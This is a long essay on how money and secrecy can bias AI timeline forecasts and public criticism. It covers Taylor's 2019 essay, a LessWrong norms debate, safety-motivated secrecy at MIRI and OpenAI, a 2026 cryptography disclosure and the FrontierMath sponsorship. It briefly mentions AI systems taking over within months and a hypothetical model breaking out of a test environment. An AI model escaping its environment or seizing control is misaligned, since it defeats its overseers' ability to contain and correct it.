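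A 2016 survey supports Krakovna. Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and their combined answer gave a 50% chance of this happening within 45 years. The executives in Taylor's survey were far more optimistic. The need to sell AI could explain their shorter timelines, but executives also know less about the technology, and the questions in the two surveys differed.

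Taylor granted that there was a pull towards mainstream opinion, including medium and long timelines, and said that it could go into the model with the other distortions. She didn't accept that the two cases were equally strong, and said she couldn't have written an equally compelling essay about the opposite bias without lying. She rightly pointed out that judges don't throw out a case because both sides can argue, and that finding one pressure doesn't make another disappear. But she had claimed that the pressures added up to a bias towards "soon", and neither she nor Alexander had measured both pressures, which is necessary to know that.

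One thread was about the technology itself, a question that evidence about funding couldn't settle. Taylor had pointed to a rough calculation about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. It gave a 99% chance that training a human-level AI would take over 10,000 times as many lifetimes of experience as AlphaZero had needed games of Go. Christiano put the chance at about 50% and couldn't see where the 99% came from. Taylor replied that acting strategically in the world for a month is much harder to learn than playing a single game of Go.

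### How much to discount an interested expert

The earlier calculation about testers who own shares also applies to forecasts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive soon. An expert with no financial stake says "soon" with probability 0.9 if that is true and 0.1 if it is false, so hearing "soon" raises the reader's belief to 69% (0.18 ÷ 0.26).

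An expert who is raising money is just as likely to say "soon" if AGI is near, but he also says it with probability 0.6 if AGI is not near, so his statement raises the reader's belief only to 27% (0.18 ÷ 0.66). The third expert in the table is the kind Krakovna described, who fears ridicule and often keeps quiet even when AGI is near.

| Expert | Says "soon" if true | Says "soon" if false | Belief after "soon" | Belief after "far off" |
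|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 0.9 | 0.1 | 69% | 3% |
| Is raising money | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| Fears ridicule | 0.5 | 0.05 | 71% | 12% |

As with the testers, the fundraiser's stake weakens his testimony but doesn't turn it into evidence for the opposite claim. His saying that AGI will come soon would be evidence against it only if he were more likely to say so when it was false than when it was true, and Taylor's essay gives no reason why he would be. Alexander made the same point with the slogan "reversed stupidity is not intelligence."

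It would take five or six fundraisers, each judging independently, to move the reader as far as one expert with no stake. If they all got their optimism from the same investors, together they count for little more than one fundraiser. The cautious researcher is under pressure in the opposite direction, so her "far off" lowers the reader's belief only to 12%, while the same words from an expert with no stake would lower it to 3%. A reader in 2019 who took both pressures seriously should have discounted the executives' optimism and some of the professors' doubt, and relied mostly on the technical arguments.

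### The forecasts seen from 2026

Six years after the argument, Constantin commented under the essay to revisit an earlier comment of hers, in which she had expected public opinion about AI to crash and legitimate research to lose funding as a result. She now wrote that she had been far too pessimistic about AI's ordinary economic and practical impact, and that the boosters, "whatever their incentives", had been right in 2019 that people underrated AI. She still thought that some of them made bad arguments and were in a hurry to reduce human thought to whatever machines could already do. But she took back some of her praise for the sceptics she had named as people who only said true things.

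When Taylor wrote, the best-known language model was OpenAI's GPT-2, which could produce a few plausible paragraphs. *The Wire* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's digest of AI news, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI said a security researcher had used one of its models to find a critical flaw in PHP, the software behind many websites. It also reports that Microsoft said that month that its diagnostic tool outperformed doctors on difficult cases, and that Hassabis now puts AGI two to three years away.

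Some forecasters from the community Taylor was criticising have good records. *The AI people have been right a lot*, by Matthews, cites Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose predictions at the end of 2024 for the following year were very accurate. Many readers of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report found the pace it predicted hard to believe. He went on to start an investment fund based on the same outlook, so he profits if investors agree with him, but most of the report's predictions turned out right.

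Alexander himself later argued for short timelines. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described how AI might overtake people within a few years. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The group behind the scenario, the AI Futures Project, is a nonprofit whose work matters more if AGI is near, so Constantin's argument applies to it. However, it pushed its dates back at the end of 2025, then brought them forward again in April 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. An organisation that simply said whatever attracted money would have had little reason to push its dates back.

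The group shortened its forecasts again on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%. In the November update, the group also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35–65%.

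The revision rests mainly on work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved on a combined set of tests 1.9 times as fast as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about how hard the tests are widen the range to between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the extra speed, but called that figure very uncertain. It also concluded that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence for this. Outsiders therefore can't check this part of the case, and the underlying data belong to Anthropic, which has a large stake in the answer.

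*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists many people who are still sceptical and others whose views have shifted sharply, including Christiano, who now thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause.

The executives' ten-year forecast runs until 2029, so it could still fail. But it already looks much better than the 45 years that researchers gave in 2016, and Taylor's dismissal of the technical case for short timelines now looks mistaken. Her claim about incentives is a separate question. By the time Kokotajlo and colleagues published their scenario, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, and their companies were raising and spending far more than in 2019. But AI had also become far more capable, and either the money or the technical progress could have shortened their timelines.

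AGI arriving on schedule wouldn't show whether money influenced the people who predicted it. In the table, the fundraiser and the expert with no stake say "soon" equally often when it is true. They differ only when it is false, so a test for bias has to look at failed predictions. Elon Musk made one in April 2019, the same spring as Taylor's essay, when he told investors that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Ten days later Tesla announced a sale of shares and bonds that raised more than $2 billion, and in 2020 it had no robotaxis. Musk may have believed what he said. To find out whether fundraisers make this kind of mistake more often than others, someone would have to collect many failed forecasts and record what each forecaster stood to gain.

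## Criticism when billions of dollars are at stake: a 2019 debate on LessWrong

Taylor's timelines essay came out during a longer argument about whether people should make such accusations in public, and in what words. For a couple of months in 2019, nine people argued about this in LessWrong comments, emails, shared documents and an eight-hour conversation. The main participants were Taylor, LessWrong moderator Raymond Arnold, and Ben Hoffman, who had worked for the charity evaluator GiveWell. That August, Arnold (2019) published long comments from a private thread between them in *Partial summary of debate with Benquo and Jessicata* (Hoffman's and Taylor's LessWrong usernames).

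### What "billions" meant

Arnold wrote in the thread that what had worked in LessWrong's early days couldn't work now, with "billions of dollars available and at stake". A reader complained that this could mean anything from a budget the group controlled to a vague hope of changing the world. Arnold replied that he mainly meant Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which had influence over billions of dollars and which LessWrong had demonstrably influenced to some degree. A post that damaged a charity's reputation could therefore cost the charity money, even if its writer had no say in any grant.

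Taylor asked whether Arnold meant that large sums make people protect their reputations, and the beliefs their reputations rest on, at the expense of truth. She thought this was true, and that members of a philosophy club with no money at stake would behave better. She and Arnold agreed on this, though neither offered measurements. One commenter thought the number of people mattered more than the money, because the kind of trust Taylor wanted sometimes exists in a company of ten but almost never survives growth to a thousand. Arnold answered that he had seen distortion in startups of five people, and that thousands of dollars could be enough to cause it. Communities often grow as they attract money, so we can't tell from LessWrong's history which explanation is right.

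### The case for plain accusations

Taylor concluded that the money made it more important that public statements be true. Funders decide on grants in private, but they rely on public discussion for background facts, so a public error can misdirect a lot of money.

Taylor described two levels of discussion norms. At level one, people argue as they would in a philosophy club, where members give reasons, avoid insults, don't silence claims because they are inconvenient, and mostly don't discuss one another's motives. Taylor thought these norms had security flaws. Taken literally, "assume good faith" implies that nobody is obfuscating, which she thought was plainly false with so much money at stake.

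Level two adds a way to talk about deception. Courts don't assume good faith, and Taylor thought it would be ridiculous if they did. But courts also give very harsh punishments to the people they catch, to make up for those they miss, and fear of punishment makes people hide more. She wanted people on a forum to be able to ask who had misled whom, as a court does, but without punishing anyone. People caught up in a deceptive pattern would face only natural consequences, such as a reputation for giving in to social pressure.

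When a large funder is involved, though, reputation affects who gets money. If a grantmaker reads that a charity's staff give in to social pressure and cuts the charity's grant, the staff may lose their jobs, however gently the critic put it. Neutral language can reduce the blame, but funders can still act on what they learn, and usually they should.

Hoffman wanted to be able to say both that an opinion was false and that the process behind it was untrustworthy, perhaps even pushing in a bad direction. When he tried, people took it as an attack. They often suggested a gentler wording that they considered equivalent, but it left out part of his criticism.

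His example was his own essay about GiveWell, which publishes estimates of what it costs to save a life. GiveWell had advised Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, not to fund its top charities in full, partly out of concern about crowding out other donors. Hoffman argued that either the estimates were wildly exaggerated or big foundations were "hoarding money at the price of millions of preventable deaths". Zack Davis, another participant in the debate, suggested "accumulating funds" instead of "hoarding money". Hoffman accepted some of Davis's other edits but thought this one removed his claim that GiveWell was piling up money by reflex, without weighing what else it could do. He was right that "accumulating" loses this, since people also accumulate money for a planned purchase. But "hoarding" conveys it mainly as an insult, and he could have stated the claim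 in a sentence.

Arnold thought honest disagreement explained most of what alarmed Hoffman about GiveWell's numbers, because Hoffman's view of which numbers were reasonable was very counterintuitive. Arnold himself had taken a couple of years to move towards that view.

The comments contained another example of politeness obscuring a criticism. A reader called Katja Grace's 2016 survey of AI researchers politer and more trustworthy than Taylor's essay. Someone replied that a person skimming the survey's abstract could easily miss its most damaging finding. The abstract gives estimates of 45 years for AI to outperform people at every task and 120 years for all jobs to be automated. Those answers hardly fit together, but the abstract presents both as useful information for policymakers. Grace later said the survey had pretty much shown that researchers' opinions are a poor guide to what will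 happen.

### Arnold's objections

Arnold also wanted people to be able to say what Hoffman wanted to say, but he thought many readers would hear it as an attack, and that others would hold back because they expected this reaction. Hoffman described the ability to speak this way as under threat, while Arnold thought it didn't yet exist in public and would have to be built. He wrote that acting as if the politics weren't there was like putting a sign that says "cold" on a broken refrigerator. He told Hoffman that his statements often looked like disguised attacks, and that he couldn't just take Hoffman's word that they weren't.

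Arnold objected to the word "fraud" because he associated it with lying that people go to jail for. A critic who uses it without meaning to punish anyone will confuse readers, and Arnold measured clarity by what readers understand. Taylor answered with a hypothetical debate in which Alice pretends not to follow Bob's simple argument and wins if the judge marks Bob down for being unclear. Her example shows that an opponent's failure to understand can't settle whether a critic was clear, especially when the opponent has money at stake. The example doesn't apply to a critic who gives a familiar word an unfamiliar meaning, since that confuses honest readers too.

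Arnold also distinguished criticism from an accusation that someone has broken a rule. A person accused of lying has to defend themselves, and an accuser who exaggerates should lose credibility. He thought that treating "did Bob lie?" as a neutral question would weaken the community's rule against lying and its ability to have rules at all. He feared most that a careless attempt to discuss deception would lead people to see appeals to truth as a political weapon, which could permanently ruin the forum as a place to discuss such things. He compared this to the American right's distrust of science.

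He also admitted that he had a more selfish reason. Tense arguments wrecked his sleep, and he said this should perhaps make him suspicious of his other arguments. Hoffman and Taylor thought fear of the powerful was distorting discussion, but Oliver Habryka, who ran the site, wrote in the private thread that he was somewhat afraid of them and felt an urge to appease them that he didn't endorse.

### Whether "fraud" can be a plain description

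Hoffman returned to the problem in March 2020 with *Can crimes be discussed literally?*, whose main example is the American plea bargain. Defendants who plead guilty in return for a lighter sentence have to affirm under oath that nobody used threats or promises to get the plea. Hoffman called this lying, and predicted that people would concede the facts but object to the word because everyone does it. He also wrote that Silicon Valley startups use business metrics as a theatrical prop for investors. He argued that because "fraud" and "lie" are terms of abuse as well as words with dictionary meanings, anyone who uses them to describe something seems to be calling for punishment. If they were only terms of abuse, people could find other words to describe the problem.

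Hoffman's accusation of lying in the plea-bargain example doesn't fit federal practice well. The rule for federal courts covers only promises "other than promises in a plea agreement", so a defendant can truthfully say that there were no others. This is a good argument for Arnold's view that accusations should meet a high standard.

Reviewers of *Can crimes be discussed literally* on LessWrong disagreed about it. Ben Pace, who works on the site, had thought it was probably wrong and confused. He later noticed how often people asked him not to talk about what some person or group had done, and decided that Hoffman was right about something important. Another reviewer thought the problem was especially relevant to AI organisations, whose staff may consider one another's work harmful but still need to share information. A third objected that "lie" and "fraud" carry shame because lying and fraud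 are bad, so any replacement would soon carry the same shame. If that is right, a neutral vocabulary would stay neutral only until people used it about real offenders, which is a serious problem for Taylor's level two.

The argument continued in 2025, when Zack M. Davis's *Some Basic Level of Mutual Respect About Whether Other People Deserve to Live* quoted Hoffman's 2019 comment and argued that softer words can't solve the problem, because the hypothesis itself is disrespectful. Habryka replied that critics who say they are "just" describing a bad process usually also want somebody punished, and that their tone shows it. He thought that when a conversation affects who gets resources, as in the boardroom of a multibillion-dollar company, speakers need to do more to prove they aren't attacking anyone. Hoffman accepted that a speaker in a quarrelsome community has to earn people's trust in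 his intentions, but he thought speech needs fewer precautions than physical contact, since people can refute a bad argument.

### Private first, public by default

Arnold tentatively proposed a compromise. Frank talk is much easier in private, but he had come to accept during the debate that private talk also lets powerful people collude.

To see how his proposal would work, imagine that Tomasz runs a research group that depends on one foundation. The foundation announces that its fellowship produced AI safety researchers at $40,000 each, because it spent $4 million and 100 fellows went into the field. Tomasz learns that 75 of them already had jobs in the field lined up, so the fellowship would have added only 25 researchers, at $160,000 each.

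1. Tomasz first raises the problem privately with the foundation's grants officer, and both expect the conversation to become public. If the foundation simply forgot to ask about earlier job offers, it can correct the figure with little embarrassment.

2. They then publish the conversation, or a summary that both endorse. If the officer thinks the fellowship made those 75 people much better researchers, readers can weigh that against Tomasz's calculation.

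3. Either of them can veto publication for an important reason. The officer might say that the conversation reveals private details about particular fellows, which would justify removing names but not hiding the $160,000.

4. If Tomasz decides that the officer is using the veto to protect the figure, he can publish anyway. Everyone has accepted in advance that this may happen, so other people should be only a little more wary of working with him afterwards.

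The first two steps would work well for an honest mistake, but the last would probably fail in the situation Arnold was worried about. Tomasz could lose his group's income by breaking the veto, while most of the benefit would go to other donors, and the officer knows this. Grantees have since described fearing their funders in this way. Tomasz might also prefer to keep quiet. Then neither of them would break the veto, and nobody else would know that they had talked. Arnold's plan would be stronger with a third participant who doesn't need the foundation's money, or with a public list of conversations that have begun.

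If Tomasz followed Taylor and published straight away, other donors would learn about the error sooner, but he would risk the same grant. To support Hoffman's stronger claim, that the foundation's way of producing estimates is untrustworthy, he would need evidence beyond one bad figure that its errors usually make its own programmes look better than they are.

### What would change their minds

Taylor and Arnold each listed things that would change their minds. Taylor considered each of hers plausible but not likely. Nobody seems to have systematically tested any item on either list, though later events are relevant to a few.

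| Who | What would change their mind | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Accusations without strong proof split communities badly | No known test |
| Taylor | Court-like language makes people hide more than it is worth | No known test |
| Taylor | Public criticism permanently drives away people with money | Grantees report fear, but nobody has measured the loss |
| Taylor | People will listen in private to a critic with the right approach | No known test |
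| Arnold | Someone he trusted proves to have been highly motivated in their reasoning | The collapse of FTX, in part |
| Arnold | An open forum that keeps taking in newcomers runs well on Taylor's norms | No known example |
| Arnold | Diplomacy costs more than defensiveness does | His own later reflections |
| Arnold | Few other people find these arguments as stressful as he does | One of the critics reported similar stress |

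Arnold reviewed the debate more than a year later and reported that it had not produced significant agreement. He had moved towards Hoffman's view on one point, and now thought people should be horrified when someone offers a gentler version of a criticism and claims it means the same, although it leaves out information. He had also promised to work out in advance what would convince him that someone he trusted was deceiving themselves or others, so that he wouldn't make excuses later. He had spent about half an hour on this and wasn't sure it had helped.

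The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to put money and careers where they do the most good, and many of its leaders had trusted him. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. His case counts against Arnold's 2019 view that the movement had a reasonably good foundation of trustworthiness. But Arnold had asked for evidence about someone he trusted, and he was thinking more of biased reasoning than of theft. FTX fell because a balance sheet leaked and customers rushed to withdraw their money, so its collapse is poor evidence about whether Taylor's norms or Arnold's would have exposed the fraud sooner.

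## Secrets kept in the name of safety

Arnold's compromise let either side veto publication if it had an important reason. In AI research, the reason people often give is that publishing would be dangerous. True information that could cause harm if it spread is called an information hazard, and the standard example is a recipe for a more contagious virus.

Suppose a charity tells donors that it has strong private reasons to expect AGI soon, but that explaining them would help careless people build it. Keeping quiet is responsible if the reasons are good, but if they are weak, it stops anyone from finding out, and the donations continue. A company can likewise withhold a model's design to keep it from criminals or from competitors, and outsiders can't tell which from the secrecy alone.

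Secrecy can also skew the public record even when everyone is honest. A commenter on Taylor's timelines essay imagined Alice, who won't discuss biological weapons in public for fear of giving terrorists ideas. If somebody writes that such weapons are too hard to use to be worth worrying about, Alice can't correct them without explaining how to use one. Similarly, if the people with the best evidence for short timelines keep it to themselves, AGI will look further away than it is.

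### MIRI's private research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor had worked, announced on 22 November 2018 that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), by its executive director, Nate Soares, explained that most results would stay inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction yet to worries about publishing dangerous work.

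MIRI was looking for basic concepts that would make the alignment problem less confusing. Soares argued that nobody can tell in advance where a basic idea will lead. He said MIRI's ideas might turn out to be like interval arithmetic, which uses an upper and a lower bound for each number. It limits the error in a calculation but doesn't make computers faster, and MIRI should spread ideas like that widely. Or they might be like probability theory, which can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself but was central to the discovery of the programs that can. Ideas of that kind might help people build AGI before anyone knew how to make it safe.

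Soares accepted that this argument matters less if AGI is near, because a new theory would then have little time to influence how people build it. A group that hides its theories because AGI is close therefore has a weak justification. Soares avoided the problem by saying that MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines and that he didn't want a policy that was safe only if timelines were short.

His other reasons had less to do with public danger. Researchers who worried about having a harmful idea held back, and reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. Writing up half-formed thoughts took time and helped few people. MIRI also expected to work faster without pressure to justify its intuitions to a wide audience. Any research group could say the same, and a critic would answer that the pressure is useful because it exposes bad intuitions.

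Soares expected secrecy to make fundraising harder, since donors would struggle to judge work they couldn't see. He wrote that MIRI could adopt the policy partly because money was less of a constraint than it had been. The fundraiser that opened four days later raised $946,981 from 345 donors, according to MIRI (2018), passing its first target of $500,000 but missing its second of $1.2 million. The previous winter's fundraiser had raised about $2.5 million, but much of that came from people whose cryptocurrency had just soared in value, so the drop is weak evidence of the policy's effect.

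Two years later, MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported less concrete progress than expected on the research directions Soares had described, and said MIRI was scaling them back. Most of its other research was private by default too, according to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020). Open Philanthropy had recommended about $7.7 million for MIRI earlier that year, and *MIRI 2020 updates and strategy*, a summary posted on LessWrong, describes the funding situation as good and says there would be no fundraiser that winter.

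Donors had therefore spent two years funding work that they couldn't inspect and that was going worse than its leaders had hoped. Outsiders might have noticed the trouble sooner if MIRI had published, though Soares complained that readers badly misunderstood even the papers it did publish. In MIRI's favour, it announced the disappointment itself, when few outsiders could have discovered it. An organisation that used secrecy mainly to keep donations coming would have been more likely to go on reporting progress.

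### OpenAI's retreat from openness

When OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Three weeks later its research director, Ilya Sutskever, emailed Elon Musk and other founders that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup".

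Sutskever was responding to an essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander warned that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps whoever is least careful. Sutskever added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, because it helped with recruitment.

The public learned of this exchange only in March 2024, when OpenAI released it to answer a lawsuit in which Musk accused the company of abandoning its mission. OpenAI chose which emails to release, but this one is partly unflattering, because it shows that the founders were attracting goodwill and staff with an openness they privately expected to be temporary. Still, OpenAI never promised in its launch announcement to publish everything forever, and it said publicly in its 2018 charter that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", as Axios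 quoted it. The email also shows that Sutskever had a safety argument for secrecy years before the company had a valuable product to protect, so OpenAI can't have invented the argument later as an excuse.

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, saying that people might use it to produce fake news and spam. Some researchers called this a publicity stunt. The company released the full model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Whatever its motives, it had named a specific danger, looked for signs of it and ended the secrecy.

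When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ChatGPT was a commercial success and Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the company. The GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Readers couldn't tell how much each reason had counted. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly in the past.

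By Sutskever's own ranking, OpenAI was mostly keeping a trade secret. Companies routinely do this, and the report openly mentioned competition first. But safety justifies withholding some of the missing facts much better than others. A detailed training method might help someone build a dangerous model, whereas a general description of the training data is unlikely to. Without that description, outsiders can't check whether the questions in the tests GPT-4 passed were in its training data.

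### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

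They advised moving quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards designed to withstand future quantum computers. These standards rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Both companies brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Switching sooner takes money and engineers, so it is better evidence than the announcement alone that they believe the problem is real.

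The case for withholding the methods is strong. Attackers could use them regardless of either company's share price, and people at risk know what to switch to, although they don't know which of their systems to fix first. The companies set no end date, but the danger will shrink as more systems switch. Anthropic had also published attacks when doing so put nobody at risk. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified form of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

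The companies' reasons for withholding the dates are less obvious. A date alone isn't enough to break a code, though it might help people work out which model found the weakness and how much effort that took. It would also show how long the companies waited before warning the public, and whether Anthropic already knew about the weakness when it sold shares to investors on 19 November. Nothing public suggests the share sale affected the timing, and the companies say they told the government promptly.

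Secrecy does the companies little harm here. The announcement advertises what their models can do without revealing to competitors how they did it. But the secrecy can't last forever. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and they themselves point out that laboratories outside America are doing research too.

### An arbiter, or a forecast with the secret marked

Commenters on Taylor's essay discussed two ways for outsiders to learn something without learning the secret. One was a trusted arbiter, who would see the private reasons and report whether they supported the public claim. The obvious objection was that nobody has everyone's trust. One commenter added that people often trust someone for private reasons, such as a conversation that left a good impression, and strangers can't share those reasons. Another replied that two people who disagree need only find a third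 whom both trust. That could settle a dispute between two researchers, but a claim made to the whole public would need many arbiters, trusted by different groups.

The other proposal was that forecasters should publish their forecast and state what share of it rests on reasons they won't reveal. This information is easier to use as two probabilities, one that includes the secret reasons and one that leaves them out. Suppose Leila puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 40%, but would put it at 20% if she ignored her secret. The secret raises her odds from 1 to 4 to 2 to 3, multiplying them by about 2.7. A reader who starts at 10% and fully trusts Leila's judgement of the secret should apply the same multiplier and end at about 23%. A reader who doesn't trust her at all should stay at 10%, but has still learned how she judges the public evidence.

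If Leila published both numbers for many near-term forecasts, outsiders could later check whether the numbers that took her secrets into account were more accurate, without learning the secrets. This would take years, though, and they would learn little about a forecaster who makes only one large prediction.

Both proposals require people to admit that they have a secret, which can reveal part of it. One commenter described a student who hopes to advise governments and hides an unpopular opinion. If he announces that he is hiding his views on a subject, a future employer will guess what they are. The commenter also cited the Space Shuttle, which the United States justified as a way to save money. It obviously wasn't, so the Soviet Union inferred a secret purpose and built a copy to be ready for it. By the commenter's account there was no such purpose, but if there had been, the Soviets might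 have found it by asking themselves what the Americans knew.

People did something similar in December 2026. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects America's classified networks, had told operators of those networks to remove several encryption methods, some of them widely used to secure websites. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes the guesses that followed. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, inferred from the list that the secret might be a way to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one of those curves was "broken", a word cryptographers use more loosely than most people do. These guesses may be wrong, but a hostile government can read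 the same list and have its own mathematicians look for weaknesses in those methods.

### Britain's confirmation as a test

Two days before the companies identified themselves, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) acted much like the arbiter the commenters had imagined. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

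His statement cleared up confusion. The day before, the NSA and two other American agencies had announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use. Many people couldn't tell whether the agencies meant Anthropic's 30 November paper on a theoretical attack on the newer standards. On the morning of 3 December, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The same day, NIST (2026), which sets America's civilian standards, said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in the newer standards. Soghoian points out that NIST seems to have meant only the published paper. Whitehouse made clear that the secret discovery was separate from that paper and concerned algorithms already in use.

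He could do this partly because the claim was mathematical, so a competent reviewer could check it without trusting the people who made it. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) uses the attacks published in July to explain how much easier some results are to check than others. The attack on HAWK ran in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme, so anyone with the code could watch it recover secret keys. The AES result was a subtler speed-up. A computer-checked proof can help with a result like that, but an expert still has to confirm that it proves the right statement. Nobody has said publicly whether the December discoveries are more like the HAWK attack or the AES result.

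It also helped that a suitable arbiter already existed. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which employs mathematicians and can receive American secrets through classified channels. The NCSC doesn't depend on Anthropic or OpenAI for income. The public could act on its verdict without knowing the secret, because NIST had published the first replacement standards in 2024.

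But Whitehouse didn't explain how the NCSC had reached its verdict, so outsiders can't tell whether British mathematicians repeated the work or relied on the American account. He vouched for the discovery but said that questions about who had made it, and why its details were secret, were for the NSA. The NCSC isn't neutral about the remedy either. It wants organisations to adopt the newer standards, and Whitehouse used the occasion to tell them that its deadlines "aren't optional". The American agencies consulted the companies before assuring the public that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

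Many of the people best able to judge the discovery distrust the agencies vouching for it. Soghoian says much of the cryptography community regards the NSA as a malicious actor. In 2013, leaked documents indicated that the agency had planted a weakness in a random-number generator that NIST had approved. Only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew of the new weaknesses. Soghoian also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has shut down the companies' cryptography research and wants a "first look" at future findings, which would give it more control over what the public hears. He proposes briefing independent cryptographers and letting them speak. They would be better arbiters for people who trust neither the NSA nor the companies, but he understands that those who know the secret have had to promise not to discuss it.

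Some claims about AI risk are easier to check than others. If a company says its model broke out of a test environment, an arbiter can read the logs and repeat the test. Secret reasons for a forecast are much harder to check.

| Secret | What an arbiter could check | What would remain a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The weaknesses announced in December 2026 | Whether the attacks work | How soon criminals could use them |
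| MIRI's unpublished research | Whether the results are sound | Whether publishing them would speed up dangerous AI |
| GPT-4's design | Its size, data and training method | Whether publishing them would make anyone less safe |
| Private reasons for short timelines | Whether the evidence exists | When AGI will arrive |

In its study of Anthropic, METR used internal data to estimate how much faster the company's models were improving. An outside group judging a forecast can measure recent progress and publish the result, but anyone who uses that result to predict a date for AGI is making a forecast of their own.

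An arbiter can only add another opinion on the judgements in the last column, so the choice of arbiter matters a great deal. If MIRI had shown its private work to a well-known sceptic who then agreed that it was too dangerous to publish, that would have persuaded people whom MIRI's friends could not. OpenAI promised in the GPT-4 report to share more details with outsiders who could advise on weighing competition and safety against scientific openness. But it didn't say who they would be, and it would presumably have chosen them itself.

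The advice that came with the cryptography secret was also easy to accept, because governments had been planning the switch for years. An arbiter who saw secret evidence about AGI and advised halting development would be asking companies to write off hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and they would insist on seeing the evidence themselves.

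## FrontierMath: a benchmark whose sponsor was not named

An outside group can test AI models and judge what they can do, but somebody has to pay for the tests. In 2024, Epoch AI, the nonprofit research group that tracks notable models, built FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, or set of questions for comparing models. OpenAI paid for it, and the public learned of OpenAI's involvement on the day the company announced a record score.

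### How the sponsorship came out

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch offered roughly $300 to $1,000 per problem. The mathematicians signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to email problems or write them in online editors, because a model trained on a test question may later reproduce the answer instead of working it out. Ars Technica reported in November 2024 that the problems stayed unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them.

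Epoch's paper that month reported that the best models solved less than 2% of the problems. It named no sponsor. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2%. A few hours before the announcement, Epoch had posted a new version of the paper with the line "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." Readers couldn't tell from this whether "support" meant money, advice or free use of OpenAI's models. Epoch also didn't mention that OpenAI had most of the problems and their solutions.

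In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong that the mathematicians had been working for OpenAI without knowing it. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reports that Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". Meyer asked OpenAI whether it had used its access to FrontierMath when training o3, and had received no reply by 21 January.

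### What OpenAI bought

Epoch AI set out the terms a few days later in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch was still finishing. These 50 were a holdout set, meaning that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

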